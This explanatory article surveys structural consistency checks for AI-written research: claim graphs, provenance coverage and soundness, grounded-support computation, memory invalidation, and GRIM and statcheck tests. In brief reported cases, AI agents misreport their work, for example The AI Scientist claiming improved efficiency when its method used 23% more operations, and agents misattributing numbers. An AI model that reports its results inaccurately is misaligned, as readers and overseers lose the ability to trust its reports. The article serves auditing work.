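# Detecting Unsupported Claims in Scientific AI Outputs with Structural Consistency Checks

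## Claims, evidence and dependencies in AI-written research

A scientific agent is an AI system that plans research, runs code or experiments and reports findings with little human direction. These agents now write complete papers, and some of their claims are not supported by their own data, code or logs. A structural consistency check looks for such claims by following recorded links from a sentence in the paper to the table cell, experimental run, program, source or earlier statement it depends on. It then applies fixed rules to test whether the two are consistent. Most research on these checks dates from 2026, and much of it consists of preprints whose authors tested their own tools.

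*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the public release of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers to recent work in physics, chemistry and neighbouring fields. Each submission includes the paper and its LaTeX source, the code, configuration files, logs and every result file the agent wrote. Some also include a transcript of the run. Each of these files is an artifact. Human researchers produce the same files but seldom publish them all, so readers of an ordinary paper can usually check its numbers only against one another. Readers with access to the agent's directory can also look for the run that produced a number. The provenance of a value or statement is the record of where it came from and how.

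A claim is a statement in a report that could be right or wrong and needs support. It can lose that support whenever the work passes from one stage to the next. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to add to an existing model, where the agent's code replaces the model instead. The resulting score is real, but it comes from a different comparison than the one planned. Later stages then build on the error. A manuscript based on a misread result can look coherent because every section repeats the same mistake (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, *ScientistOne*, 2026).

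### A small example

Suppose an agent studies whether temperature data improve forecasts of electricity demand in two towns. Its paper has one table, of mean test error in megawatts (the error on data held back from training):

| | Northby | Southby |
|---|---|---|
| Without temperature | 50 | 40 |
| With temperature | 45 | 42 |

The log contains the same four test errors, each with a validation error measured on the data the agent used for tuning. The validation error for Northby with temperature is 43. The program, forecast.py, trains one model per run. Five sentences in the paper each have a different problem.

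| Fault | Sentence in the paper | Content of the files |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | "Each run took eleven minutes." | No timings anywhere |
| Contradicted value | "With temperature, the test error in Northby was 44." | 45 in table and log |
| Misattributed number | "With temperature, the test error in Northby was 43." | 43 is the validation error |
| Method the code does not implement | "Each forecast averages five models." | forecast.py trains one |
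| Overstated conclusion | "Temperature data improve demand forecasts." | Error falls in Northby, rises in Southby |

A misattributed number is a real value from the agent's files that the paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. It is easy to miss because a search of the files for the number finds a match. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled were misattributed. Seeded errors are faults like these that researchers plant to test whether an audit finds them.

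### Four types of claim

Meng and colleagues at Google sort claims by the evidence each needs. The single principle of their Chain-of-Evidence standard is that a reader must be able to trace every claim through a recorded chain to a grounding source.

A citation claim, such as "earlier studies found that demand follows temperature", must cite a work that exists in a scholarly database and whose content matches the description. A numerical claim, such as the 45 megawatts, must be traceable to a recorded output (an execution log, a measurement or a simulation result). A methodological claim, such as the five averaged models, must be traceable to the code that implements it. A conclusion claim must follow from numerical claims, methodological claims or both, by reasoning that a reader can check. Three of the five faults above are in numerical claims. An invented reference would have been a fault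 in a citation claim.

Meng and colleagues deliberately leave qualitative observations and theoretical properties off the list, since these require expert judgement. They do not prescribe a design for agents, and they hold human authors to the same requirements. Their own system, ScientistOne, is an attempt to meet the standard. They audited it alongside four other systems on 75 agent-written papers, and each of the other four showed at least one systematic failure.

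### The claim graph

Conclusion claims rest on other claims, so a list that pairs each sentence with a file is too simple a record. A dependency is a recorded link from a claim to an artifact, source or other claim that it rests on. Claims and evidence joined by dependencies form a claim graph.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, give an exact version for agents that analyse data. Their graph G = (V, E) has two kinds of node and three kinds of edge:

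V = V_data ∪ V_claim
E = E_comp ∪ E_ground ∪ E_derive

Data nodes are raw files and computed values, and claim nodes are sentences. A computational edge runs from one data node to another, such as from the Northby readings to a variable the program computes from them, with the value 45. A grounding edge runs from a data node to a claim, such as from that variable to "with temperature, the test error in Northby was 45". A derivational edge runs from one claim to another. For example, the claims that the error was 45 with temperature and 50 without it each have an edge to "temperature lowered the error in Northby by 10%". No path may loop back on itself. Traceability can then be checked as reachability, by following the edges backwards from a final claim and testing whether every claim on the way leads back to raw data.

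Software adds the computational edges automatically, by comparing the program's variables before and after each step and parsing the code in between. The agent declares the other two kinds. Jin and colleagues write that the software's check "enforces provenance, not semantic truth": it will not ground a claim in a variable that does not exist, but it will accept a misleading description of one that does.

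*EviGraph* (2026) uses a different graph, a chain that runs from Problem through Gap, Hypothesis, Experiment and Finding to Claim. Its instructions allow the graph-building agent to add a "supports" edge only where the finding supports the claim at its stated scope. The agent therefore has to judge what the finding and the claim mean before it adds the edge, and anyone who later checks the graph relies on that judgement.

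A log of the agent's actions cannot replace either graph. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, an early paper-writing agent from the company Sakana. The agent was trying to reduce the computation needed for training. Its method improved accuracy but used 23% more arithmetic operations, yet the manuscript reported improved training efficiency. The logs contained the code and both results but nothing that connected the word "efficiency" to the accuracy figure, and the evaluators spent hours reconstructing that step by hand.

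### What a claim record holds

The Agent-Native Research Artifact, a format that Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, replaces the paper with a folder in four layers: the scientific reasoning, the code, a history of the research that keeps its dead ends, and the raw evidence. Every claim has its own entry in a text file in the first layer. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, list the fields of such an entry. For the one defensible finding in the example, the main ones might read:

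| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The assertion | Adding temperature lowers the mean test error |
| Conditions | The cases the claim covers | Northby only |
| Falsification criteria | What would disprove it | Test error with temperature equal to or above the error without |
| Proof | Link to the supporting experiment | E1, the two Northby runs |
| Dependencies | Other claims it rests on | C1 (error without: 50), C2 (error with: 45) |

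Two further fields hold the claim's current status and a description of its evidence.

A claim's conditions set its scope, the cases it covers, and a checker who ignores them will reject sound claims. He and colleagues illustrate this with a published claim that one measure predicts a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than a second measure does, on four named datasets. The correlations support the claim on all four. On a fifth dataset the order reverses, with a correlation of 0.582 for the first measure and 0.980 for the second, but this doesn't refute the claim because the claim expressly excludes that dataset.

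All these fields still contain prose, so somebody has to decide that "lowers the mean test error" refers to two particular cells of the table and to a comparison between them. This step is called binding. It ties the words of a claim to specific quantities, cases and evidence, and it has to happen before any fixed rule can run.

### Structural and semantic checks

A structural check tests whether the recorded links and values fit together under fixed rules. A semantic check assesses whether the sentence accurately describes what the evidence means. A person can make this judgement, as can a language-model judge, which is a language model that reads the claim and its evidence and gives a verdict.

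Two of the four measures in the Auditable Autonomous Research standard of Rasheed and colleagues bring out the difference. Provenance coverage concerns whether a reader can trace the claims at all:

PCov = claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims

Provenance soundness concerns whether the sources support them. For each pair of a claim c and a source s that it cites, let v(c, s) be a number between 0 and 1 for how far s entails c, and let τ be a threshold that suits the field:

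PSnd = cited pairs with v(c, s) > τ ÷ all cited pairs

Suppose the agent in the example had attached a source wherever it could: the table cell to the 44, the log line to the 43, forecast.py to the five models, and the table to the conclusion. Four of the five faulty claims would then have a source, so coverage would be 0.8. Soundness would be 0, because none of the four sources supports its claim. Coverage is measured over all claims but soundness only over claims with sources, so a report with one well-sourced claim and ninety-nine unsourced ones would score 1 for soundness.

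Checking coverage requires only the links. Checking soundness generally requires reading both texts. In their worked example, Rasheed and colleagues take v from a model trained to judge entailment, so the score is an estimate with its own errors. Fixed rules can still check part of soundness. Once someone has matched "the test error in Northby" to one cell, comparing 44 with 45 takes no judgement. If the log labels its columns, a rule can also tell a validation error from a test error.

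The third measure, contradiction transparency, is the share of real conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. Its weakness is that someone must first find all the conflicts to calculate that share. The fourth measure, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim from the claim itself, its part of the graph and the cited sources. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an easier way to estimate this. They call an agent auditable only if checking its work takes far less effort than producing it, and a system that forces reviewers to rerun experiments does not meet that definition. Meng and colleagues, by contrast, rerun the submitted code as part of their audit.

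Liu and colleagues use the same division in their review process. Level 1 is a deterministic check, taking seconds, that each claim has its required fields and each reference points to something that exists. At Level 2, an AI reviewer spends minutes scoring criteria that include whether the cited experiments address the claim. One of their own records contains a mismatch that Level 1 would miss, which shows why both levels are needed. The record states that their converter turns papers into the new format "without information loss", but its falsification criterion tolerates a drop of up to 5% in the accuracy of answers to questions about the paper. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a similar tool whose structural rules issue warnings but never block an author, because the rules cannot judge content.

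### Unsupported, contradicted and false

A claim is unsupported when the available record contains no adequate evidence for it, but it may still be true. The runs in the example may well have taken eleven minutes each without anyone saving the timings. Alfaqeeh and colleagues told their annotators to label such a value "not found" and declined to call it fabricated, since an agent can compute a number and not save it. The annotators also traced more than half of the claims that an automatic checker had failed to certify.

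A claim is contradicted when the recorded evidence shows it to be false, as with the 44. This verdict is only as reliable as the record, because the log line itself could be wrong. A claim that matches the record can also be false. If forecast.py computes the error incorrectly, the log, table and text can all give 45 and all be wrong. The misattributed 43 is unsupported because its source measures something else, and it is also contradicted because the log contains the correct test error.

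Published figures often blur these categories. Wang and colleagues sort claims into supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) and unverifiable, then combine the last two in a "claim drift rate". On one task, a rival to their own system had a 100% drift rate for claims about its implementation because all 16 were unverifiable, although the auditors had confirmed no mismatches. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides separate verdicts for unsupported and contradicted claims, but its worked example gives the "unsupported" verdict to a reported gain of 4.2 percentage points that the experiment log contradicts.

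### Records written during the research and afterwards

Each of these verdicts depends on who made the record and when. An agent can write the record as it works. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that commits its plans to version control before running the experiments and adds to its records without overwriting them. The agent stores each claim with its evidence and a note of whether the claim is exploratory, and it supplies one script that regenerates the reported numbers. With these records, a reader can see that the plan came before the result, which no one can establish by reconstructing the record from a finished paper.

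The alternative is to rebuild the links later. Liu and colleagues offer a compiler that converts an existing paper, and its code if available, into their format. This is the only option for work whose links nobody recorded at the time, but it introduces errors. When He and colleagues tested claims in 33 compiled artifacts, eight conflicted with their evidence. Two of these conflicts came from errors in the published papers and four from the compiled artifacts. In one artifact, the compiler had swapped two column headings, but the published claim held.

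Checks on finished files do work on more systems than checks that need records made during the work. Meng and colleagues could apply their four "forensic" checks to all five systems. A fifth check, which follows numbers through links written during drafting, worked only for ScientistOne, the one system that had written such links. Many designs fall between these two approaches. The "live" recorder of Liu and colleagues does not interrupt the researcher and the agent while they work, and extracts decisions and results from the session when it ends.

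Even a record made at the time cannot establish that nothing was omitted if the agent under audit is its only author. This holds even if nobody has tampered with the record since, according to a result by Zhao and colleagues cited in *Record Sufficiency* (2026). *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) therefore has the surrounding application, rather than the agent, watch the workspace and fingerprint each file as it changes. The application does not fingerprint files above 512 megabytes, but it marks the gap. It also does not watch work that the agent hands to a specialist agent. It reconstructs that work from the specialist's own record and fingerprints the files when it collects them, possibly some time after the specialist wrote them.

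## Checking the graph of claims for missing, circular and outdated support

A program can find certain faults in a claim graph without reading its sentences. It can report that a claim has no evidence behind it, that two claims rest only on each other, or that a conclusion still depends on a dataset the agent has discarded. These checks cannot detect when a claim is linked to something that does not support it.

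### Rules for single nodes and links

*EviGraph* permits five kinds of link among its six kinds of node, and each kind has a fixed start and end:

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| identifies | Problem | Gap |
| motivates | Gap | Hypothesis |
| tested-by | Hypothesis | Experiment |
| produces | Experiment | Finding |
| supports | Finding | Claim |

A validator checks every proposed graph against this schema. Both ends of a link must exist and have the right types, so an agent cannot present a prediction as a result by linking a hypothesis straight to a claim. Each node needs a unique identifier and its required fields, and each reference to a source or log must lead to something the system received.

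The validator also rejects loops, although the schema already rules them out because every permitted link leads one step further down the table. The same rule prevents one claim from supporting another, so EviGraph would have to attach the 10% improvement in Northby directly to findings. If the agent reasoned in a circle from one claim to another, the circle would exist only in the prose, which the validator doesn't check.

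Other rules check that required links exist. EviGraph starts writing a paper only when every retained claim has at least one complete chain linking it to a hypothesis through a finding and an experiment. A graph with no claims would pass that test, so the system also requires at least one retained claim and every output specified in the task. A language model then judges the meaning of each link, for instance whether the experiment could distinguish the predicted outcome from its opposite.

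*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* describes a looser format, the blueprint, which an author or an AI agent fills in alongside the paper. A blueprint can link one claim to another, and it gives each claim a status of draft, stated or supported. About a dozen lint rules check it ("lint" is the programming term for tools that flag suspicious patterns in code). Some rules test support. A "supports" link from a claim to its own evidence is almost certainly backwards, and a claim marked supported needs at least one incoming "supports" link from a node that has grounds of its own. Other rules test the argument's structure, especially for circular support, and the rest catch unknown types, unknown statuses and empty labels.

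These rules warn but never block, partly because the right repair can be unclear. If a claim is marked supported but has no incoming link, the author may have forgotten to record the evidence, or may be taking the proposition as given, in which case the node should be an assumption. The graph doesn't show which of these repairs is right. A blueprint can also begin as a plan, with draft claims and missing evidence, so a tool that refused incomplete graphs would be useless early in a project. Blocking would probably also tempt authors to add any link that cleared the message. Blocking suits EviGraph better because a program writes the graph. When the graph fails, the system tries to repair it, and if the computing budget runs out first, it returns an incomplete result and no paper.

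### Computing which claims have support

Rules that check one link at a time miss faults that span several links. Two claims that support each other both have incoming support. So does every claim after the first in a long chain, even if the first has no support. A checker has to work forwards from the evidence to find these faults.

The graph also has to show which premises belong together. *Epistemic Infrastructures* illustrates this with its own central argument, which concludes from three premises that the filters of scientific publishing have lost much of their power: producing a paper used to take enough effort to deter weak work, it now takes far less, and checking a paper has not become easier to the same degree. None of these premises supports the conclusion alone. Linking each one to the conclusion separately would imply that each was sufficient, so the blueprint routes all three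 through a single "synthesis" node. A lint rule flags any synthesis node with only one supporter, because these nodes are meant to combine several premises.

Call a set of premises that jointly support a claim a justification. A claim may have several, any one of which is enough. The procedure for finding supported claims is then short:

1. Start with the accepted evidence, such as datasets and logs.
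2. Add every claim that has at least one justification whose premises are all in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

In symbols, let X₀ be the accepted evidence and write (P, c) for a justification of claim c by the non-empty set of premises P. Each round computes

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ ∪ {c : some justification (P, c) has P ⊆ Xₙ}

The set never shrinks and the graph is finite, so the process stops after at most as many productive rounds as there are claims. The result is the least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the evidence and every claim that follows from it through the recorded justifications. Any claim outside this set is unsupported.

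In an eight-node version of the electricity example, the agent tries to explain its results with two further claims about heating and offers each as the reason for the other. The last two columns show the round in which each node enters the set, first with both datasets and then without the Southby readings.

| Node | Content | Justifications | Both datasets | Without node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
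| 1 | Northby readings | accepted evidence | start | start |
| 2 | Southby readings | accepted evidence | start | withdrawn |
| 3 | Temperature lowers the error in Northby | {1} | round 1 | round 1 |
| 4 | Temperature raises the error in Southby | {2} | round 1 | never |
| 5 | Temperature changes the error in at least one town | {3} or {4} | round 2 | round 2 |
| 6 | Temperature helps in one town and hurts in the other | {3, 4} | round 2 | never |
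| 7 | Most homes in Northby have electric heating | {8} | never | never |
| 8 | Cold days raise demand in Northby | {7} | never | never |

With both datasets, nodes 3 and 4 enter in the first round and nodes 5 and 6 in the second, and a third round adds nothing. Nodes 7 and 8 stay outside because each depends on the other for support, even though both would pass the rule that a supported claim needs an incoming link. Both claims may be true, and the agent could probably confirm node 8 from the Northby readings, but the graph contains no record that it did.

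Suppose the agent discovers that the Southby meter was faulty and withdraws node 2. Node 4 loses its only justification, and node 6 also loses its support because it needs both town results. Node 3 still supports node 5. A cruder program that deleted everything downstream of the faulty data would also have deleted node 5.

A cruder program can also keep claims that have lost their support. Suppose a housing survey had supported node 7. Node 7 would then have entered the set, followed by node 8, and the loop between them would have been harmless. If the agent later withdrew the survey, a program that removes a claim only when none of its supporters remain would keep both nodes, because each still supports the other. Recomputing the set from the remaining evidence avoids this mistake. The example also shows that banning loops is stricter than requiring grounded support, since a ban would have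 rejected the graph even before the survey was withdrawn.

The answer depends on the starting set. An author who takes electric heating as given can include node 7, and node 8 will follow, as long as the record marks node 7 as an assumption so that readers know what the result depends on. The procedure checks only support. It needs further rules to handle objections, which can defeat a claim even when all its premises stand.

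### Withdrawing evidence

Computer scientists worked on the withdrawal step decades ago. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, trace their method to truth maintenance systems, programs that record the justifications for each conclusion. Jon Doyle's 1979 system relabels dependent conclusions when a justification fails. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If the two datasets in the example count as assumptions, node 5 has two sets, {1} and {2}, node 6 has one, {1, 2}, and nodes 7 and 8 have none. To withdraw the Southby readings, the program ignores every set that contains 2. It doesn't have to repeat the rounds and can keep the results with and without Southby side by side.

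PACMI applies the idea to the long-term memory of AI agents. An agent that has stored "the user lives in Sydney" may also have stored restaurant suggestions and commuting plans that depend on it. When the user moves to San Francisco, a language model compares the new fact with the stored memories and identifies the memory it replaces. Software marks that memory as superseded and follows its outgoing links. It marks memories that the old fact supported as needing verification, and decisions that used those memories as historical only. The software deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

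This cascade is more cautious than the grounded-support procedure. In the electricity example, it would mark node 5 for verification as soon as the Southby readings were removed, even though node 3 still supports it. This extra check is a small burden for an agent with time to do it. The benchmark that Wang, Liu and colleagues built gives no evidence for or against this caution, because every case has the same chain of three memories, in which no memory has two independent supporters.

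The benchmark has 100 cases and 300 questions. PACMI made 3 errors and the best of five comparison methods made 29, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.56 × 10⁻⁶). The cascade accounted for less than half of that gain. When Wang, Liu and colleagues switched it off, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0574). Removing a separate step, which checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact, raised errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions. The cases were also small, with six stored memories each. The agent could read five items at a time, and the new fact was among them 98.7% of the time, so the model usually had the information it needed even without the labels.

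The links came from the benchmark's annotations, so PACMI did not have to infer that the restaurant suggestion depended on Sydney, and the correct labels followed mechanically from those links. The experiment therefore tests what an agent can do with a correct graph. Wang, Liu and colleagues say the test still needs to be repeated with links inferred by a language model and with links corrupted at known rates.

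One comparison method, which had a language model rewrite old memories in place when new facts arrived, answered only 42% of the historical questions correctly. Research records could lose their history in the same way, so an agent that withdraws a dataset should keep the old claims and their links, marked as withdrawn, to let readers see what an earlier draft relied on.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where nobody has recorded the link. In its tests, one agent leaves a team, four others change the shared work, and the first agent returns with its old notes. Some changes are explicit, such as a record that one hotel booking replaces another. Others are implicit. For example, the team changes the destination, which makes a saved train recommendation useless even though no message mentions the train. For implicit changes, TRACE first scans for any event that might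 have altered a premise of a saved note. A language model then judges, for each pair of event and note, whether the event invalidates the note.

On a benchmark of implicit changes, TRACE's overall accuracy was 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points higher than that of the strongest method in the main comparison, depending on the language model. With one of those models, removing the test for implicit changes lowered accuracy by 25.8 points. On a benchmark of explicit replacements, TRACE brought no consistent gain because ordinary storage rules already handled them. Following recorded links is thus nearly a solved problem, and the hard part is noticing dependencies that nobody wrote down. Doing so takes a lot of computation. CUPMem, a rival method that updates its whole memory as each change arrives, reached 80.6% on a subset of the implicit cases, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but CUPMem used about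 four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

EviGraph regenerates outdated claims as well as marking them. In one run on text classification, the recorded gap in earlier work was that researchers use needlessly complicated classifiers, but the agent's hypothesis was about the internal attention patterns of a language model. The structural rules passed because the experiment ran without trouble and every link had the right type. A language model detected the mismatch, and EviGraph then replaced the hypothesis, the experiment, the finding and the claim in that order. Its instructions require it to regenerate every dependent node even when the old content still looks plausible. It saves a copy after each step and discards a repair that increases the number of weak nodes or breaks a previously valid chain.

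### Working backwards from a conclusion

A reader who doubts one conclusion usually starts there and works backwards through its support. The clearest example is in mathematics. leanblueprint, a tool for people who translate proofs into a form that the program Lean can verify, records a long proof as a graph of definitions, lemmas and theorems. Links show what each statement uses, and a flag shows whether Lean has verified it. If a lemma is unverified, every theorem that depends on it is not yet fully verified. Terence Tao and his collaborators used such a graph to formalise a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and contributors could work on a single lemma without understanding the whole proof. An audit of the graph can still mislead, because if a proof is badly divided, one large lemma can contain all the difficulty.

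Blueprints adapt this format to research that no program can verify. A status of "supported" therefore records only the author's position. An AI agent can audit a claim and its direct support, and attach a "risk" node with an objection. The author can answer the objection, revise the support or lower the claim's status. *Epistemic Infrastructures* does not measure how many errors such audits catch, and it presents the expected saving in reviewers' effort as an untested hypothesis.

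*QuantumMind* (Zuo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does evaluate an audit, though only for one narrow kind of claim, that a quantum computer could solve a given problem faster than an ordinary one. Language models match the problem to a known quantum technique. Software then checks the match against ten fixed rules, one of which requires the problem statement to include every assumption the technique needs, and compiles the saved record into a graph. Starting from the final claim, the software follows permitted kinds of link and collects each node it reaches until it finds no new ones. The result is again a least fixed point, but unlike the grounded-support procedure, this one collects everything the claim is connected to through those links, whether or not the premises hold.

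Five further checks determine whether the graph passes. A path of support must lead to the claim, and every requirement of the technique must have an entry. The graph must account for known obstacles, such as the overhead of loading the data. It must match the saved record and the software's verdict, and any claim of novelty must stay within its permitted limits. The graph fails if any check fails, and an unresolved check produces a warning. A proposal that concludes there is no speedup can also pass if its record meets the same requirements.

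On 582 problems, 99.8% of QuantumMind's graphs passed the audit, against 43.6% for the best of seven comparison systems. However, blinded reviewers gave all eight systems similar average scores, between 2.01 and 2.27 on scales from 0 to 4 for technical validity, auditability and usefulness, and rated several rivals slightly above QuantumMind. The audit also suited QuantumMind because its workflow follows the rules that the audit enforces, and some rivals made far fewer calls to a language model. Zuo and colleagues say that a positive verdict guarantees consistency but does not prove the algorithm correct.

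One of their examples shows the difference. The task was to estimate how many items in a list satisfy a condition. To reach an error of ε, the proposed quantum method needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε, while ordinary sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε². The proposal passed all ten rules and the graph audit. A final screen still sent it back for reformulation, because nobody had established what resources each quantum query would take to build or whether sampling was the best ordinary method.

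Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, trace errors through records that contain no claim graph. They study agents that answer hard questions through long sequences of searches and tool calls. Suppose an agent concludes from a search snippet at step 3 that most homes in Northby have electric heating. It uses this claim to choose a forecasting model at step 6 and repeats it in the final answer at step 9. A check on that answer would locate the error at step 9, even though it began at step 3.

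Their system, DRIFT, first has a language model list the agent's claims, with the step that introduces each one, the step where it first matters and the later steps that reuse it. It then rates the evidence for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Finally, it traces the doubtful claims through the steps that depend on them. DRIFT marks a step as an error only if the agent commits to an unsupported or conflicting claim there, builds on it or puts it in the answer. Weak evidence alone is not enough, because a research agent has to try out ideas.

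To test this, Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 records from two agent frameworks and three language models. Models proposed possible errors, and seven human experts checked them, each spending more than 300 hours on the task. About two thirds of the records contained at least one error, as did 36.9% of the records that ended in a correct answer. On a verified set of 1,000 records, DRIFT located errors, including the first one, up to 30 percentage points more accurately than the other auditing methods, depending on the model and method compared. Because DRIFT uses a language model to list the claims and judge the evidence, it can miss a dependency or include a false one, which an audit of recorded links cannot do.

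### Supported claims and matching numbers

EviGraph's main experiment shows that one kind of consistency is weak evidence of another. It compares EviGraph with two other systems that write complete papers, NanoResearch and AutoResearchClaw. All three used the same language model (qwen-3.6-plus), computing environment and time limit per experiment. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one with 25 machine learning topics and one with 20 tasks across seven areas such as computer vision and audio.

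The experiment scores the papers on two measures:

Claim support rate = claims that the run's records support ÷ all claims extracted from the paper

Experimental data consistency = reported values that match the run's records ÷ all reported experimental values

| System | Claim support rate | Experimental data consistency |
|---|---|---|
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
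| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |

NanoResearch had the most accurate numbers but the lowest rate of supported claims. A paper can report every score correctly from its logs and still contain explanations, generalisations and claims of novelty that no experiment tested. Nearly half of AutoResearchClaw's numbers were unmatched, but its rate of supported claims was almost twice NanoResearch's. *EviGraph* also reports the average of the two measures, on which EviGraph ranks first at 62.79%, but averaging hides these differences. The accuracy of the numbers is the relevant measure for judging whether to trust a paper's tables, while the rate of supported claims is more useful for deciding whether to rely on its conclusions.

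Language models produced both measures. One model extracted the claims and values from each paper, and another judged them without knowing which system had written the paper. The judge was told to count a claim as supported only if the run's records backed every essential part of it, including its scope and any comparison, and not to treat a "supports" link in EviGraph's own graph as evidence. A number had to match for the same metric, method, dataset and setting. The extracted claims could include broad or implicit statements, which are hard to ground and lower the rate. They could also include statements about earlier research, and because the judge had only the run's records, it could easily count a true statement about the literature as unsupported.

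Even so, 37.85% is surprisingly low for a system that writes a paper only after every claim in its graph has a validated chain of evidence. The strict scoring must explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is that the graph holds only the main claims, while the finished paper contains many more sentences that a reader could want evidence for. A language model reviews the draft against the graph, but the low score suggests that it misses many unsupported claims. The experiment also cannot show how much of EviGraph's lead comes from checking the graph, because its developers did not test the system with individual parts removed. EviGraph runs small pilot experiments to discard weak hypotheses early, and that alone could leave it with claims that are easier to support.

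## Checking stated numbers against the paper's own tables

A claim can have a complete chain of support and still contain a wrong number. If the paper includes the values used to calculate that number, a program can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Psychologists were already checking human-written papers this way in 2015.

### Two tests from psychology

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, needs only a mean and the number of answers used to calculate it. Suppose 28 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper gives a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. Since 28 × 5.19 = 145.32, the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146, which give means of 5.18 and 5.21. No set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean of 5.19, so either the mean or the sample size is wrong, or the paper has left something out, such as a missing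 answer.

The mean of n whole-number answers must be a multiple of 1/n, so a mean printed to two decimals can fail the test only if n is below 100. When several questions per person are averaged, every answer counts toward n, so 28 people answering four questions each give 112 answers, too many for the test. *The GRIM Test* applied the method to 260 recent articles from leading journals and could test only 71 of them. Of those, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

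The program statcheck recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05. Psychology papers print it beside a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Those two figures determine the p-value, so the paper contains everything needed to check it. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps:

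1. Convert the article to plain text.
2. Find every result written in the exact style of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05".
3. Recalculate the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
4. Compare it with the printed one. A mismatch is an inconsistency, and it is a gross inconsistency if it changes whether the result is significant.

The comparison has to allow for rounding. A paper might report "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055, but the printed 2.0 could stand for any value from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from .0613 down to .0498. Statcheck accepts the result because some of those p-values are below .05.

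Among 16,695 articles with results that statcheck could read, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. The rates for individual p-values were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, because half of these articles contained 11 or more results, any of which could be inconsistent. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Authors may check welcome results less carefully, but Nuijten and colleagues say they cannot determine the cause from their data. An inconsistency also doesn't show which number is wrong. In "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001", the p-value may be right and the author may have typed 1.203 instead of 12.03.

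Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier hand check of 49 articles and found that the program read 67.5% of the results. Most of the results it missed had an extra figure between the test statistic and the p-value, or were in tables. It also flagged some correct p-values that had been adjusted for multiple tests.

Both tests can run on thousands of papers because the relation between the numbers is the same in all of them. A claim such as "our method trains 8.4 times faster" has no such fixed relation, so someone has to specify which two entries in which table to divide before a program can check it.

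### The contract behind a testable claim

ARATest, He and colleagues' tool for the Agent-Native Research Artifact format, stores that specification with the claim. It adapts property-based testing from software engineering, in which a programmer states a property that must hold for every input and a generator supplies inputs to try. For example, reversing a list twice must give back the original list. For a research claim, the property is the relation the sentence asserts, and the inputs are usually entries in the paper's tables.

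A declaration binds the claim to its property through a contract with three parts. Take the claim "with temperature, the test error is lower in both towns" from the electricity example:

| Part of the contract | What it fixes | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, P | Which cases count | Northby and Southby |
| Observed quantities, O | Which values to read for each case | Test error with and without temperature |
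| Relation, Q | The comparison, the number of cases that must pass and the treatment of rounding | The first value is lower than the second in every case |

If R(x) is the recorded evidence for case x, the test is

for every x with P(x): Q(x, O(R(x)))

The declaration contains table coordinates but no results, so the same test can run again when the table changes. Whoever writes the declaration chooses the relation from a catalog, which has six relations for published tables. Four compare methods, checking whether one method beats another on every named dataset, beats another on at least a minimum number of them, improves some results without harming others, or beats every eligible competitor. The other two check whether a stated number matches a calculation and whether a count is right. A language model may write the declaration, but fixed code always computes the verdict.

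The code first decides whether the relation holds, fails or remains undecided in each case. It then combines the cases into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Claim about every case | Claim about at least k cases |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Every case passes | At least k cases pass |
| Violated | At least one case fails | Fewer than k cases could still pass |
| Inconclusive | No case fails, but at least one is undecided | Neither of the above |

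In the example, temperature lowers the error in Northby but raises it in Southby, so the claim about both towns is violated. A claim about at least one town would hold. If the code cannot find a value it needs, it gives no verdict.

A case can be undecided because the printed numbers are too coarse. For two values a and b whose last printed decimal places have units u_a and u_b, ARATest computes

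d = a − b and ε = max(u_a, u_b) / 2

and leaves the case undecided if |d| < ε. With 84.75 and 84.77, ε is 0.005 and the difference of 0.02 is decisive. With 30.8 and 30.84, ε is 0.05 and the difference of 0.04 is not. Two identical printed values are also undecided. The rule covers rounding only, so a difference can pass it and still be random variation between runs.

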